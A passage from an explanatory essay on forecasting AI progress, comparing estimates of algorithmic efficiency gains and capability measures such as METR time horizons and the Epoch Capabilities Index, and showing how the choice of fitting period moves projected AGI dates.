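The 2024 study assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this assumption could distort the result. If developers with better methods need less data, for example, the fit will underestimate the value of data and overestimate the value of time.

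There is some evidence of this. The study's exponent for data, β, was 0.04, while controlled experiments gave about 0.37. With the study's figures, better methods alone increase the effective amount of data about 2.5-fold a year, but using 0.37 for β reduces that growth to 10% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for other reasons and the bias could also run the other way.

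In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the innovations directly by training small models with and without them. Most of the changes saved less than half the computation each, and together they gave less than a tenfold gain. The large exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers. The transformers' advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower one.

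Extended to the training runs of 2023, these results imply a 3,360-fold total gain since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. The move to transformers and DeepMind's better balance of model size and data accounted for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. On this view, most of the gains came from using a few inventions with more and more computation, and developers who stayed at a small scale made much less progress.

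The measured rate of efficiency gain depends on the older model chosen for comparison. A series of modern transformers, trained with more computation each year, gains 63% a year over LSTMs, but its advantage over a plain transformer stays at twofold, so the annual gain by that comparison is zero. Someone who extrapolates the 63% could predict large efficiency gains that developers already using transformers would not get.

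These results are extrapolated from small experiments. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the extrapolation spans five orders of magnitude of computation, and suggests that better training data explain much of the progress instead. Its author, who also worked on the 2024 study, calls Whitfill's objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". He still finds it plausible that efficiency improves several-fold a year, because several methods support this.

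Later estimates that use test scores are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain of about sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) reports 16- to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. The last column below shows how long better methods alone would take to match a thousandfold increase in computation.

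| Estimate | Yearly gain | Years for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 9 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.7 | 7 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 (range 1 to 50) | 4 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 (range 2 to 50) | 3 |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | 1.7 to 2.5 |

The first two estimates concern text prediction, while the last two include post-training. A forecaster needs one of these rates to convert computation into a date, and the choice can move the date by years.

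### What forecasters extrapolate in 2026

By 2026, forecasters had largely turned from perplexity to measures of what AI systems can do. One of the best known is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system with a time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

The Epoch Capabilities Index instead combines many tests into one score. Tests soon become too easy for new models, and harder ones can't distinguish between old models, so no single test gives a long series. Ho, Denain and colleagues describe the method, which assumes that

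score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the difficulty of the test and α a constant for how steeply scores on that test rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, defines the scale with D = 0 and α = 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula gives them 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. Models that have taken both an easy and a hard test link the two, and the researchers fitted all the values together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests.

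Both measures avoid several weaknesses of compression scores. They test tasks directly, so a forecaster doesn't have to infer abilities from a small change in bits. They also reflect improvements from post-training and allow models of any size. Testers can apply them to closed models without access to token probabilities.

The two measures also agree fairly well. Ho, Denain and colleagues used a model's capability score to predict the logarithm of its time horizon, and the score explained 85% of the variation. This is some evidence that both measures reflect a common improvement, although many of the tests cover mathematics and reasoning. A single score also can't show how models differ in their strengths. Claude models, for example, did better than their overall score predicted on a programming test and worse on a test that used images.

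The fitting period still affects the date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for the full series since 2019. A system with a horizon of 5 hours would need five doublings to reach a month of work, or 160 hours, which would take 1.2 years at the faster rate and 2.7 years at the slower one. Reaching a horizon of a year of work, or 2,000 hours, would take 2.1 years at the faster rate and 4.6 years at the slower one.

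The capabilities index has a similar break. The best models gained 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, compared with 0.55 over the whole period. Ho, Denain and colleagues extended the 0.55 trend from late 2025 and got a score of about 4.4 in October 2028. Starting from GPT-5's score in August 2025, the faster rate reaches 4.4 in early 2028 and the slower one in mid-2030.

These dates differ by much less than the compression dates because progress on the index is faster and more regular. The two index rates differ by a factor of two, while the enwik8 rates in the first table differ by a factor of 18. Neither index rate is certain to last. A forecast fitted to the index in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because developers then introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The researchers'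 method for detecting such accelerations also reported one 38% of the time on simulated data that had none.

Choosing the threshold for AGI also requires judgement. Nobody knows which capability score would amount to AGI, and the researchers say it is unclear what even a score of 3 means. A time horizon is easier to interpret, but a forecaster must still decide whether AGI requires tasks of a month, a year or longer, and whether succeeding half the time is enough.

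Forecasters also look at coding uplift, which is how much faster programmers work with AI, and at AI companies' revenue. Uplift is directly relevant to whether AI will speed up its own development, but writing code faster doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same amount. Revenue shows that customers find the systems useful, though it also depends on prices and on how quickly businesses adopt them. To turn either into a date for AGI, a forecaster has to choose a level that counts as AGI, as Barnett did with 0.6 bits per character.

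All of these trends plot progress against calendar time. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that better methods pay off mainly at larger scale, a shortage of chips or electricity would slow progress both by limiting computation and by reducing the gains from new methods. AI systems that took over more of the research could speed it up. A line fitted to earlier years would not account for either change.
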